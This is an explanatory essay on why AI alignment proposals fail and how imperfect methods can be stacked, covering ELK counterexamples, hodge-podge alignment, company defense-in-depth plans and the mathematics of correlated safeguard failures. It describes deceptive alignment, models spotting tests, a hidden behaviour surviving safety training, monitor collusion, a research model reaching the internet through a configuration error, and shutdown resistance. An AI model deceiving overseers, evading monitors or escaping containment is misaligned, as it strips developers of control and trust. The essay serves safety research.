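# What to do with AI alignment proposals that fail as complete solutions

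## What does it mean for an alignment proposal to fail?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems behave as people intend and, above all, on keeping very capable systems from causing catastrophic harm. Researchers have proposed many methods, and nearly every one has a known way of going wrong. Critics then say that the proposal "fails", but that word covers several different findings. Some rule out any use of the method, while others show only that nobody should rely on it alone.

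### How developers train a model

Most proposals change or add to the process developers already use to make large AI models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of this process. In the first stage, pretraining, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the strengths of its internal connections, to reduce its errors. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which has learned a great deal but follows instructions poorly.

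Developers then refine the base model. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward it for desirable outputs. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, but honesty and harmlessness are harder to check, so developers rely on people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the main model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

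These training procedures reward something other than what developers want. A model in pretraining learns to predict the next word, while its developers want an accurate and helpful product, and these aims only partly overlap. RLHF narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because human feedback can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically flawed (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025). Alignment proposals try to close the rest of the gap or limit the harm it causes.

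A complete solution would keep AI systems safe by itself, at every level of capability that matters. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) say that every existing technique has failure modes, which they define as conditions under which the risk that the technique won't keep a system safe is too large to ignore. By this definition, a technique with a failure mode may still work well when those conditions are absent. Whether a proposal fails also depends on its goal. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes solving the problem from avoiding it, handling it, solving it forever and solving it completely. A method that won't last forever might still help people handle the next few years.

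### Four ways to fail

Some methods work up to a certain level of capability and fail above it. RLHF is the standard example, because raters can reward true statements only while they can tell which statements are true. Past that point, training continues but rewards whatever convinces the raters.

Greater capability also brings the risk of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as if aligned in training while holding other goals. A model that could work out how its training operates might behave well to avoid modification or to reach deployment, then act differently once people could no longer correct it. Good behaviour in training would then be poor evidence of how the model would behave later. Dung and Mai call the experimental evidence for deceptive alignment tentative, and they think the tendency would be most dangerous if it appeared early, before developers had applied their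 safety training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use. A deceptive model would need this ability, though a model can have it without deceiving anyone.

A proposal can also fail because of a worst-case counterexample, which is a situation someone can describe, likely or not, in which the proposal goes wrong. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out a research method at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) based on finding such situations. Its example is an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plan whose predicted video looks best. Some plans would make the video look good by swapping in a fake diamond or tampering with the camera. The AI must have represented the tampering somewhere in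 order to predict the video, so the natural remedy is to train an add-on, the "reporter", to answer questions using the AI's internal computation. People can supply the right answers only in simple cases, and the hope is that a reporter trained on those will also answer honestly in hard ones.

The counterexample is a reporter that works out what a human viewer would believe after watching the video. It gives the same answers as an honest reporter on every simple case, so training doesn't favor either one. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when the answer matters. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) uses a procedure in which a "builder" proposes a training strategy and a "breaker" describes a case that defeats it. One plausible case is enough to rule the strategy out, and Christiano and colleagues apply this rule regardless of how likely the case is. ARC's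 *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". A counterexample therefore shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work, but not how often it would fail.

Other proposals depend on a subproblem that nobody has solved. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) includes one called microscope AI, in which developers train a model purely to predict data. They use transparency tools, which are methods for reading a network's internal workings, to confirm that the model is not pursuing aims of its own. People then use the same tools to extract what the model has learned, and make the decisions themselves. The scheme needs far better tools than existed in 2020. It also needs a way to tell modelling from optimizing, and Hubinger doubts that a clean line exists, because a model that can answer "what is the best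 action for this agent?" is probably running some kind of optimization. These problems don't refute microscope AI, but it depends on further research, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still describes techniques for explaining a model's internals as unreliable.

Finally, a proposal can be safe but too impractical for anyone to use. Dung and Mai give the example of building only AI systems as capable as those of 2010, which could not cause a catastrophe but which almost no developer would settle for. The burden of making a system safe is usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax. Jan Leike, in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, divides it into lost performance, the expense of the alignment work, and the delay before release. Hubinger gives practicality the same weight as safety, noting that doing nothing is very safe but does not help. Two of his four tests concern alignment: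 whether the training objective is one that people would want a model to pursue (outer alignment), and whether the trained model in fact pursues it (inner alignment). The other two are whether a leading team could do the training without losing its lead, and whether the finished system would do the jobs people want done.

Cost is the least permanent of these objections. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR2*, define the tax on a reasoning model as the drop in its average score on harmless reasoning tasks after safety training:

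$$T = \max\big(0,\; J(\theta_0) - J(\theta)\big)$$

Here $J$ is the average score, $\theta_0$ the model's weights before safety training and $\theta$ the weights after. The gradients $g_s$ and $g_r$ give the directions in which the safety loss and the reasoning loss rise fastest, and each training update moves the weights against them. For a small step of size $\eta$, the safety part of the update changes the reasoning loss by roughly $-\eta\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$. If the gradients agree, the inner product is positive and the reasoning loss falls. If they conflict, the inner product is negative, and the method subtracts from $g_s$ the part that opposes $g_r$, which brings the inner product to zero.

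Sun and colleagues report better safety with no loss of general reasoning on models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. Their mathematical guarantee is narrower, covering only small steps and the kinds of reasoning task in the training mix. When safety and reasoning conflict severely, the subtraction also removes much of the safety signal. To limit this, they train on the reasoning examples that conflict least. The method avoids the loss in performance but still adds development work, because it needs extra training stages and a second model to grade answers. Even so, a proposal that is impractical now may become practical as methods improve.

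### What can be left over

A proposal that fails as a complete solution may still serve as a layer or supply a component, two uses that are easy to confuse. A layer is a protection meant to stop harm even if the other protections fail. A component is a part of the proposal that researchers build into another method.

A car's handbrake is a layer because it works by its own cable, so the driver can still use it if the fluid leaks out of the foot brake. It is weaker than the foot brake, and nobody would want to rely on it every day, but it adds redundancy. A better seal inside the foot brake is a component. It may make the brake fail far less often, but if the seal fails, the brake fails too, and a driver without a handbrake has no other way to brake.

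The same technique can be a layer or a component, depending on where developers use it. Transparency tools are a layer when people inspect a finished model and discard it if they find something wrong. In relaxed adversarial training, developers train the model to lower an overseer's estimate of how likely it is to behave catastrophically. If the overseer uses transparency tools to form that estimate, the tools are a component. Hubinger sees a reason to use them during training, since a deceptive model might fool a late inspection, and it would be better to keep deception from arising. But the tools then no longer provide an independent check, because the training has pushed the model towards clean readings. Five of his eleven proposals include relaxed adversarial training, so the failure of one need not mean that relaxed adversarial training itself has failed.

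Defenders of an old proposal like to say that it has come back under a new name, so when one of its components appears in a later method, we need to distinguish direct reuse from independent rediscovery. Direct reuse means that the later method demonstrably took an idea from the earlier proposal, because its makers cite the source, build on its code, or say where they got the idea. Independent rediscovery means that the later method resembles the earlier proposal but did not come from it. A quantilizer is a proposed AI that picks at random among fairly good actions instead of always taking the best one. If a newer method also limits how hard an AI optimizes, that resemblance alone doesn't show that it came from the quantilizer. Independent rediscovery is a sign that an idea meets a real need, but it gives the earlier proposal no credit for causing the later one.

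Some methods are worth keeping in reserve in case conditions change, as Dung and Mai recommend. Their example is a training approach designed to produce agents that do not resist being switched off. It is not yet clear whether ordinary training will lead to serious resistance, but if it does, developers who have already tested an alternative could adopt it quickly. A method in reserve protects nobody until it is used, and an idea that exists only on paper is hardly a reserve, because someone would have to develop it during the emergency.

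A failed proposal may leave behind only a lesson. Christiano and colleagues said in advance that they would count it as success to find either a strategy that survives every attack or a test case that defeats every strategy they could think of. Their successive failures narrowed the problem. Even when they assumed the best case for debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, they found a gap. The most efficient model of the world that an AI learns might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber". They called the task of finding this correspondence "ontology identification" and from then on treated it as a separate problem.

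### Defense in depth

Engineers in dangerous industries practise defense in depth. Because they do not expect any single protection to be perfect, they use several, so that the system stays safe even if some fail. The best-known picture of this comes from *Human error*, an article about medical accidents by the psychologist James Reason (2000). A hospital or a power station has many defensive layers, made up of people, procedures, and equipment such as alarms and automatic shutdowns. Each layer is like a slice of Swiss cheese, with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but an accident happens when holes in many slices briefly line up and let a hazard through.

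Reason traces the holes to two sources, and nearly every accident involves both. Active failures are slips and violations by people in direct contact with the system, and their effects are usually brief. Latent conditions are weaknesses left by earlier decisions of designers and managers, such as understaffing or an alarm that nobody trusts, and they can lie dormant for years.

People who know the Swiss cheese model can interpret it differently, though they tend to assume they agree. In *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, Perneger (2005) surveyed 85 people, mostly in health-care policy and quality management, who said they knew the model well. The survey asked how to make a system safer in the model's terms. Two of the correct answers were plugging a hole, which improves an existing protection as the better seal improves the brake, and adding a slice, which provides another protection,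 like the handbrake. Plugging a hole was chosen by 89 percent, and adding a slice by only 32 percent. The volunteers were self-selected and the questionnaire was homemade, so the percentages deserve little weight, but the large gap suggests that people more readily think of improving a protection than adding one.

The holes often line up because one condition makes several layers fail at once, rather than by chance as Perneger describes. Such a condition is called a common cause. *Swiss cheese model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, gives the example of a rushed operation in which a technologist hangs an X-ray film backwards, the surgeon does not notice, and the team hurries or skips marking where to cut. These look like separate safeguards, but haste weakens all of them. The entry describes failures with a common cause as distressingly common in health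 care.

AI developers have adopted the same strategy. Bengio and colleagues draw their own Swiss cheese diagram, whose layers are, in order, training methods such as RLHF, filters on a product's inputs and outputs, monitoring after release, and society's ability to absorb harm. They call every current technique flawed but expect the combination to protect much better than any one alone.

Dung and Mai contrast this approach with what they call the unitary model of AI safety, the search for a single extremely dependable technique. They think the unitary model is weaker because a catastrophe would be so harmful that safety has to be extremely reliable, and they doubt that any one technique can be. As part of their evidence, they cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which RLHF, supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training (training a model to resist attacks) together failed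 to remove a hidden behaviour from a model. But this result is as much a reason to distrust the three combined as to distrust each one alone.

ARC's search for a strategy with no counterexample is a unitary approach. Christiano and colleagues worry that a method which works on AI at human level may break soon afterwards, with too little warning for anyone to devise a replacement. They also consider a layered answer to their puzzle about an AI guarding a diamond, which is to fit the vault with many independent sensors. They think this is a sensible precaution but are unwilling to rely on it, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI they had built to guard it.

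## Why keep a proposal that is known to fail?

A search for a strategy with no counterexample can succeed only if such a strategy exists. Cleo Nardo thinks many alignment researchers expect the solution to be a single method. *Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* (Nardo, 2022) explores the possibility that the only thing that will work is applying every half-finished method at once, an approach Nardo calls hodge-podge alignment.

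Nearly everyone in the field already supports research on many methods, but usually because nobody can tell in advance which one will succeed. On that reasoning, once one succeeds, the rest have no further use. If Nardo is right, the rest stay in use, because the finished system needs what each line of research produced. A proposal that fails as a complete solution, which someone looking for a single winning method would have good reason to drop, is then worth keeping if the combination is better with it.

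### From primitives to assemblages

Cryptographers build complicated protocols from small, well-studied algorithms called primitives, and when one turns out to be broken, they can replace it with another that does the same job. Nardo wants a catalogue of alignment primitives that can be used in the same way, and gives an example that uses four. Boxing means running the AI on a server with no network connection, where it can reach a person only through a narrow channel. Quantilization means choosing at random among good actions. Impact regularisation penalises actions that change the world a lot, and interpretability turns a neural network into a smaller diagram of concepts that people can understand.

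*Towards Hodge-podge Alignment* describes a combined system in which the AI ranks its possible actions by the best available measure of human values, taking the impact penalty into account, and picks at random from the top 1 percent. The AI communicates only through a one-kilobyte plain-text channel. People inspect a simplified version of each of its networks throughout training, evaluation and deployment.

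Only some of these parts protect against each other's failures. The impact penalty is a component of the quantilizer, because it changes the ranking from which the quantilizer draws. If the penalty misjudges an action, the quantilizer does not catch the mistake. The box is a separate layer, because its channel stays narrow however badly the AI ranks its actions.

Nardo suspects that this AI would be safer than one with any of the four protections alone, but isn't sure the scheme would work. People already know how to make a safe AI that can't do much, so the combination would have to offer a better trade-off between safety and competence. Nardo leaves open whether it does.

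Nardo borrows the type signature from programming to work out which primitives can be combined. A function's type signature gives the kind of object it takes in and the kind it returns, but not what it does in between. Impact regularisation takes a reward function (a rule for scoring behaviour) and returns another reward function, so a developer could apply several penalties in a row. Quantilization takes a ranking of actions and returns a single action, so one quantilizer's output can't be another's input.

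Connecting primitives whose types match produces what Nardo calls an assemblage. Some sets of primitives can't be connected, while others can be connected in many ways because the same primitive can appear more than once. Nardo sketches a formal version in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things compose, but doesn't use it to prove that any assemblage is safe.

Each primitive also has documentation, which describes how it should behave, and an implementation, which is the code. Nardo calls an assemblage reliable if a sound argument leads from the documented behaviour of the parts to that of the whole, experiments show that the code behaves as documented, and every smaller assemblage inside it is also reliable. A part's documentation can be modest. A quantilizer that draws at random from the top 1 percent is working as documented even when it draws a dangerous action. So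 a proposal that fails as a complete solution can still be a dependable part, if someone can say exactly what it does dependably. The whole assemblage has to meet a much higher standard, because Nardo would deploy one only if its documentation included "everything goes well".

Developers might search for such an assemblage by adding primitives to a capable but unsafe AI until it became safe, or by removing them from a safe but useless AI until it became useful. Nardo compares this to moving the control rods in a nuclear reactor. But reactor operators have instruments that show how close they are to danger, while developers have only their tests, which a model may recognise as tests.

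### Uncertainty, Swiss cheese and synergy

Nardo's arguments for combining methods rest on different assumptions. One is that if researchers have twenty methods and good reason to think that at least one works, but don't know which, they can use all twenty. Nardo expects this situation because researchers show little sign of agreeing on a best method, and may not agree before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The argument holds even if the other nineteen methods all fail in the same cases, as long as the good method still works when combined with them.

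DragonGod, a commenter replying to Nardo, conjectured that a well-constructed assemblage keeps every safety guarantee of its parts, so that if any strategy is viable, an assemblage containing it is viable too. The conjecture depends mostly on what counts as "well-constructed". Nardo expected exceptions, such as an AI modifying itself with tools meant for its overseers.

The Swiss cheese argument applies to a worse situation, in which none of the twenty methods is reliable but at least one will probably stop any given failure. Nardo thinks this situation is likely because intelligence is messy, both in people and in existing AI systems, and a messy thing may have no simple, reliable safeguard. Messy things usually have layers of protection, as in aviation safety, internet firewalls and the immune system. The argument depends heavily on the methods failing in different cases, and the alignment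 researcher John Wentworth objected that most alignment ideas fail in roughly the same ones.

Nardo is least confident about synergy, the hope that methods which all fail alone will succeed together. Another commenter, Dalcy, pointed out that this hope conflicts with the rest of the plan. Type signatures and documentation are there to make combinations predictable, and a predictable combination won't work unexpectedly well. If the parts are specified too vaguely to predict how they combine, the combination might just as easily have unexpected flaws that a misaligned AI could exploit. Synergy also gives up redundancy, because if no method works without the others, losing one may make the whole system fail.

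Some of Nardo's reasons are practical. Researchers have proposed many ideas that nobody has implemented, and implementing them takes more software engineers and fewer mathematicians than most alignment research does. Many people could work on different primitives at once, and Nardo began by asking what the field could do with more than 6,000 full-time staff. In a comment, DragonGod added that ready-made modules would lower the alignment tax, since a developer who wouldn't redesign a system for safety might still attach a module to it. Another commenter, Jon Garcia, doubted that companies competing on power and efficiency would attach twenty modules.

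### What engineers already do

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, broadly agreed with Nardo and expected successful alignment to combine several methods, at least for AI that has not improved itself into a true superintelligence. Millidge was more sceptical that category theory could prove such a combination safe, but thought it might help people think about it.

The mere possibility of failure can't be enough to rule out an alignment method, because every bridge and computer network in use could fail in some imaginable case. Engineers build bridges with generous safety margins and redundant supports, so that a bridge stands even if some supports give way. They don't try to make it survive every possible attack. Computer security is a closer comparison, because its defenders face people who search for weaknesses. They use several overlapping protections and hire testers to break in. They seldom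 try to prove a whole system secure, because such a proof is extremely expensive where it is possible at all, and a proof about the code doesn't stop an intruder who tricks an employee into handing over a password.

The methods available for stacking fall into three groups:

- **Alignment** aims to produce an AI that doesn't want to cause harm. It includes human feedback, better reward functions and interpretability tools that look for deception.
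- **Constraint** limits how capable the AI is or how hard it optimizes, for example by quantilization or by restricting its computing power.
- **Containment** stops an AI that does want to cause harm, using boxing, constant monitoring, and tripwires that shut it down automatically.

Methods from different groups can make up for each other's weaknesses. Many alignment methods fail only when an AI is very capable or optimizes very hard, and constraint can keep it below that point. A constrained AI would also be worse at escaping containment. A method with a known failure mode is then usable as long as something else keeps the AI out of the conditions where the method fails. But if the constraint fails, the alignment method fails too, because the AI is then in conditions the method can't handle.

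### A more modest version

The name "hodge-podge" makes it easy to object that twenty bad methods don't add up to a good one. Charlie Steiner, commenting on Nardo's post, compared the plan to designing a fusion reactor by combining the features of twenty that don't work. Another commenter, Vaniver, preferred the older phrase "defense in depth" because it implies less. Vaniver doesn't expect miscellaneous methods to succeed when thrown together, but thinks no single defense is trustworthy enough to use alone. Developers can accept this view while putting most of their effort into the best method they have.

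How they should divide that effort is a harder question. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (Oscar Delaney, posting as OscarD, 2025) gives several reasons to spread it across layers, although Delaney had become suspicious of defense in depth after hearing only praise for it. The first is that spending on any one layer has diminishing returns. A country's tenth nuclear warhead adds far more to deterrence than its thousandth, so at some point the same money does more good in another kind of defense. Working on several layers also uses a wider range of skills. Biosecurity needs microbiologists, engineers and policy specialists, and a field that worked on only one layer would waste some of their skills.

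Another reason is that people are bad at proving things safe in the real world. Programmers can check code thoroughly, feel sure of it and still miss a flaw, so it makes sense to hedge by adding imperfect safeguards as extra layers. Even a layer that seldom stops an attack may delay it. A border outpost won't defeat an invading army, but it can raise the alarm, slow the advance and use up some of the attacker's resources while the main force prepares.

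OscarD also notes that different threats need different defenses. Laboratories that screen orders for synthetic DNA may stop someone from making a dangerous virus, but they won't detect one that spreads from animals. Surveillance of animal diseases has the opposite gap. This is a good reason to fund both, but having both adds no redundancy, because only one defense covers each threat. The same is true of a filter that blocks users' requests for help with weapons and a monitor that watches for a model pursuing aims of its own, so counting safeguards can overstate how much redundancy there is.

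A commenter called zeshen replied that safety engineers add a second barrier however good the first is, and that having two doesn't excuse making either of them weak. In zeshen's account, engineers don't see a choice between one strong barrier and many weak ones. OscarD answered that budgets are limited, so someone still has to choose between strengthening a few layers and adding more. Both points seem right. Vaniver's principle is a good reason to have a second layer, but we can't use it to decide how much to spend on that layer.

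### Methods in reserve

Developers can't stack every method on the same system. Dung and Mai point out that human feedback, feedback from other AI systems and interpretability-based methods all fit the usual process of pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Debate instead assumes that a model gains its abilities and its alignment in the same process. Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain and predict but not act, needs a new design and new training methods, and researchers don't yet know whether it can be combined with the usual process. Developers can't simply add Debate or Scientist AI as another layer, but they could keep both ready.

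A reserve protects against a change in conditions that makes today's whole approach unsuitable, such as the resistance to shutdown in Dung and Mai's example. Stacking helps when a method in use today fails, but more layers built around the same training might not help much after such a change.

Google DeepMind already keeps something like a reserve against misuse. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and adds certain protections only if it finds them. It can prepare those protections in advance, using forecasts of when a model will gain those capabilities. For misalignment, Shah and colleagues concentrate on methods that developers could apply quickly to current systems, because they find it plausible that very powerful AI will exist by 2030. They say that slower research,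 such as applying formal mathematical methods to AI, is also worth funding. Dung and Mai's argument applies most strongly to this slower research, which nobody could complete quickly.

It is also reasonable to keep a method ready in reserve if its alignment tax is too high today, since developers may accept a higher tax after a scare. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and to early signs that its next model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also expanded its monitoring, which now uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

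### What AI companies have adopted

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both say they rely on defense in depth, but they differ in how much they argue that their layers will fail separately. Google DeepMind has two lines of defense against misalignment. The first is training that aims to produce an aligned model. Shah and colleagues expect this to leave some gaps, so the second limits the harm a misaligned model could do. This means treating the model as an untrusted insider, like an employee who might be a spy, and restricting and logging what it can access. Monitors that use little compute check its outputs and pass the most suspicious cases to more capable monitors that use more.

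The second line of defence is designed on the assumption that the first has failed, which makes the two more independent. But Shah and colleagues also describe ways the two could fail together. AI systems do much of the monitoring, and a misaligned monitor might collude with a misaligned model by not reporting it. They say any argument that monitoring keeps the system safe has to hold up against this kind of collusion. They also warn against training a model on its monitor's verdicts, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. They therefore don't take independence for granted, but the two lines could still fail for a common reason.

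Google DeepMind has since put more weight on the second line of defense. A plan it published in June 2026 assumes that some of its AI agents will go rogue and relies on monitoring and access control, according to *Google DeepMind has a plan to protect itself* (Kahn, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists "AI control" (protection against a model that may be misaligned) separately from training, safeguards during use, and monitoring after launch.

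OpenAI took a similar position in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025). The company doubts that any single intervention will be the solution and describes layers of safeguards that would all have to fail before an incident could occur. Following the example of aerospace and nuclear power, it combines several kinds of safety training with monitoring and information security. It says that each safeguard has its own strengths and gaps, but doesn't argue that the gaps fall in different places. It does test its safeguards both individually and end to end, and the end-to-end tests could reveal several failing together.

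By August 2026, OpenAI was describing monitoring, alignment and security as three safeguards that reinforce each other. It had designed new network controls so that one compromised program could not by itself open a path to the internet. These controls are designed to fail independently, but they all belong to the security safeguard, and OpenAI offers no similar argument for the three safeguards together. It also expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. It sees this as crucial because all three safeguards would then improve as models do. But all three would then also depend on those models, and a flaw the models share could weaken every safeguard.

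OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, extends defense in depth across a model's whole life, from research through employee use to public release. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before each new stage, as EconoTimes reports in *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. The company had learned from the Hugging Face incident in July that isolated computing environments alone could not contain its most capable models. In September its monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1. One layer caught what another had let through, as stacked safeguards should. But the monitors could hardly have revealed an escape that they also missed.

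OpenAI's monitoring also shows why a layer that only delays a model can be useful. Under the August rules, the company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then had another 30 minutes to pause the activity unless they established that it was a false alarm. A barrier that held a model back for two hours would be useless alone, but it could give staff enough time to do this. By November, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt. The same control system also stops the output of the most capable research models if the system itself becomes unavailable.

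A safety case is a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough to operate, and it is the natural place to argue that layers fail independently. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls such documents an aspiration. It acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of AI capability.

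## How much risk does an imperfect layer remove?

A safety case that relies on several safeguards needs an estimate of their joint failure rate, or how often they all fail at once. The separate failure rates aren't enough to calculate it, because it also depends on how much the failures overlap. Ten safeguards that each fail in 10 percent of cases might all fail together in 10 percent of cases or almost never.

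### Multiplying the failure rates

Two layers fail independently if the failure of one doesn't change the probability that the other fails. The probability that both fail is then the product of their separate failure rates, and for $N$ independent layers that each fail with probability $p$, the probability that all fail is $p^N$. Dung and Mai use this rule to explain the appeal of stacking layers. One layer that fails 1 percent of the time leaves a risk of 1 percent, while ten independent layers that each fail 10 percent of the time leave a risk of $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. But if the ten layers always fail together, the risk is 10 percent, which is worse than using the single layer.

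Millidge's case for stacking uses the same rule but misprints it as $(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is a layer's chance of failing. That expression gives the chance that no layer fails, which is 35 percent for ten layers with $p = 0.1$. If it were the risk that the whole stack fails, worse layers would reduce the risk. Millidge clearly meant $p^N$, because the accompanying text describes a risk that shrinks rapidly towards zero as layers are added. The misprint doesn't affect the argument, and Millidge also warned that the independence assumption was too optimistic.

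Nobody could confirm a failure rate like one in ten billion by testing. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, calculate that to be 99 percent confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 uses, testers must see about 4,600 uses without a failure. In proportion, one in ten billion would take about 46 billion. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the failure rates life-critical software needs, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also think the other arguments for independence are too weak to make it an axiom. A very small joint failure rate therefore nearly always comes from multiplying separate failure rates, and it is only as reliable as the assumption that the failures are independent.

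### Correlation between two layers

For two layers there is an exact formula that doesn't assume independence. Let $X_1$ equal 1 when the first layer fails and 0 when it works, and define $X_2$ in the same way for the second. The joint failure rate $P$ is the average of $X_1X_2$, and the covariance of the two variables is $P - p_1p_2$. Their correlation $r$ is this covariance divided by both standard deviations, which are $\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}$ and $\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$. Rearranging gives:

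$$P = p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If both layers fail 10 percent of the time, the square root is 0.09. The joint failure rate is then 0.01 with no correlation, 0.055 with a correlation of 0.5, and 0.1 with a correlation of 1. With a correlation of 0.5, the second layer fails in 55 percent of the cases that the first layer misses, which are the only cases where it matters. It still removes nearly half of the remaining risk. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to the safeguards around language models and make the same point, that a positive correlation reduces the benefit of a second layer without making it worthless.

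The correlation can mislead when the two failure rates differ. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, gives the highest value it can reach when $p_1$ is the smaller rate:

$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

When two layers fail 10 and 50 percent of the time, the correlation between their failures can be at most one third. At that seemingly mild correlation, the weaker layer fails every time the stronger one does, so it removes no further risk.

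The formula also assumes that both layers receive the same input. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that real safeguards often run in sequence, so one that rewrites a prompt changes the next one's input.

We also can't extend the formula to three layers by measuring every pair. Suppose three layers each fail half the time, and no two are correlated. If they are fully independent, all three fail together in one case in eight. But with the same pairwise figures, they could also all fail together in one case in four, or never. To estimate how often three or more layers will all fail, we need some explanation of why they fail together.

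### One shared cause

In the simplest case, a common cause disables every layer at once. According to Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, the nuclear industry led the development of methods for estimating such failures, beginning with a reactor safety study in 1975.

The most basic of these methods, the beta-factor model, divides each component's failures into two kinds. A fraction $\beta$ comes from a shared cause, and the rest are independent. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software manual, spells out the main assumption: when the shared cause occurs, every component in the group fails. For $N$ equal layers the joint failure rate is then approximately:

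$$P_N \approx \beta p + \big((1-\beta)p\big)^N$$

The second term shrinks quickly as $N$ grows, but the first doesn't depend on $N$. If each layer fails 10 percent of the time, and a tenth of those failures come from one shared cause, such as a corrupted log that every monitor reads, then that cause alone makes all the layers fail together 1 percent of the time. A second layer reduces the total failure rate from 10 percent to 1.8 percent, and a third reduces it to about 1.1 percent. The next seven layers together remove less than a tenth of a percentage point. Giving some of the monitors their own log would reduce the risk far more than adding those seven layers.

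The model is crude because it assumes that a shared cause disables either every layer or none, so it can't represent a fault that disables three of ten monitors. Engineers have developed more detailed models for such cases. The model also needs a value for $\beta$. Reactor operators can estimate one from records of past breakdowns, but AI developers have no such records for methods they haven't used yet.

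### Cases that are hard for every layer

Layers can also fail together without sharing an event or a part. The clearest explanation comes from N-version programming, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification. A computer runs all the programs and takes the majority answer. Advocates of the method expected teams that never spoke to each other to make different mistakes.

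Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development isn't enough. They imagine the whole population of programs that teams might write. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the fraction of those programs that fail on it, which later writers call the difficulty of the input. If two programs come at random from this population, both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. So for any one input, the failures really are independent. But a user doesn't know which input will come next, and averaging over all the inputs gives:

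$$P = E[\theta^2] = \big(E[\theta]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term is the product rule. The second is the variance of the difficulty, which is zero if every input is equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and the product rule underestimates the risk.

To see how large the effect can be, suppose that 90 percent of cases are easy and a layer fails in 1 percent of them, while the other 10 percent are hard and a layer fails in 91 percent of those. The average failure rate is $0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.91 = 0.1$, the same as before. Two layers built independently leave a joint failure rate of 8.3 percent:

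$$0.9 \times 0.01^2 + 0.1 \times 0.91^2 \approx 0.083$$

The chance that all ten layers fail is still 3.9 percent, because their failures are correlated. Once the first layer has failed, the chance that the case is a hard one rises from 10 percent to 91 percent, so the second layer will probably fail too.

In every row of this table, each layer fails in 10 percent of cases when measured alone:

| How the failures are related | Two layers | Three layers | Ten layers |
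|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | 0.1% | one in ten billion |
| A tenth of failures share one cause | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| A tenth of cases are hard for every layer | 8.3% | 7.5% | 3.9% |
| Layers always fail together | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Each extra layer still catches 9 percent of the hard cases that reach it, so hard cases, unlike the shared cause, don't set a minimum risk. But it takes 25 layers to get the joint failure rate below 1 percent, a level that two independent layers would reach. An attacker who searched for hard cases would succeed much more often than these averages suggest, because all ten layers fail on 39 percent of hard cases.

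Making the layers better at easy cases barely helps. If they never failed on an easy case, each layer's failure rate would drop from 10 percent to 9.1 percent, but two layers would still both fail 8.3 percent of the time. A developer who tests layers one at a time would therefore overestimate how much the stack had improved.

Low failure rates don't remove the problem either. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, about 99 percent of inputs cause no failures in any program, and the average program fails on only 2 in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. With the assumed spread of difficulty across inputs, reaching that rate takes seventeen programs. Eckhardt and Lee chose that spread themselves because they had no data on how difficulty varies in practice. The figure of seventeen depends on their choice,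 though the general result doesn't.

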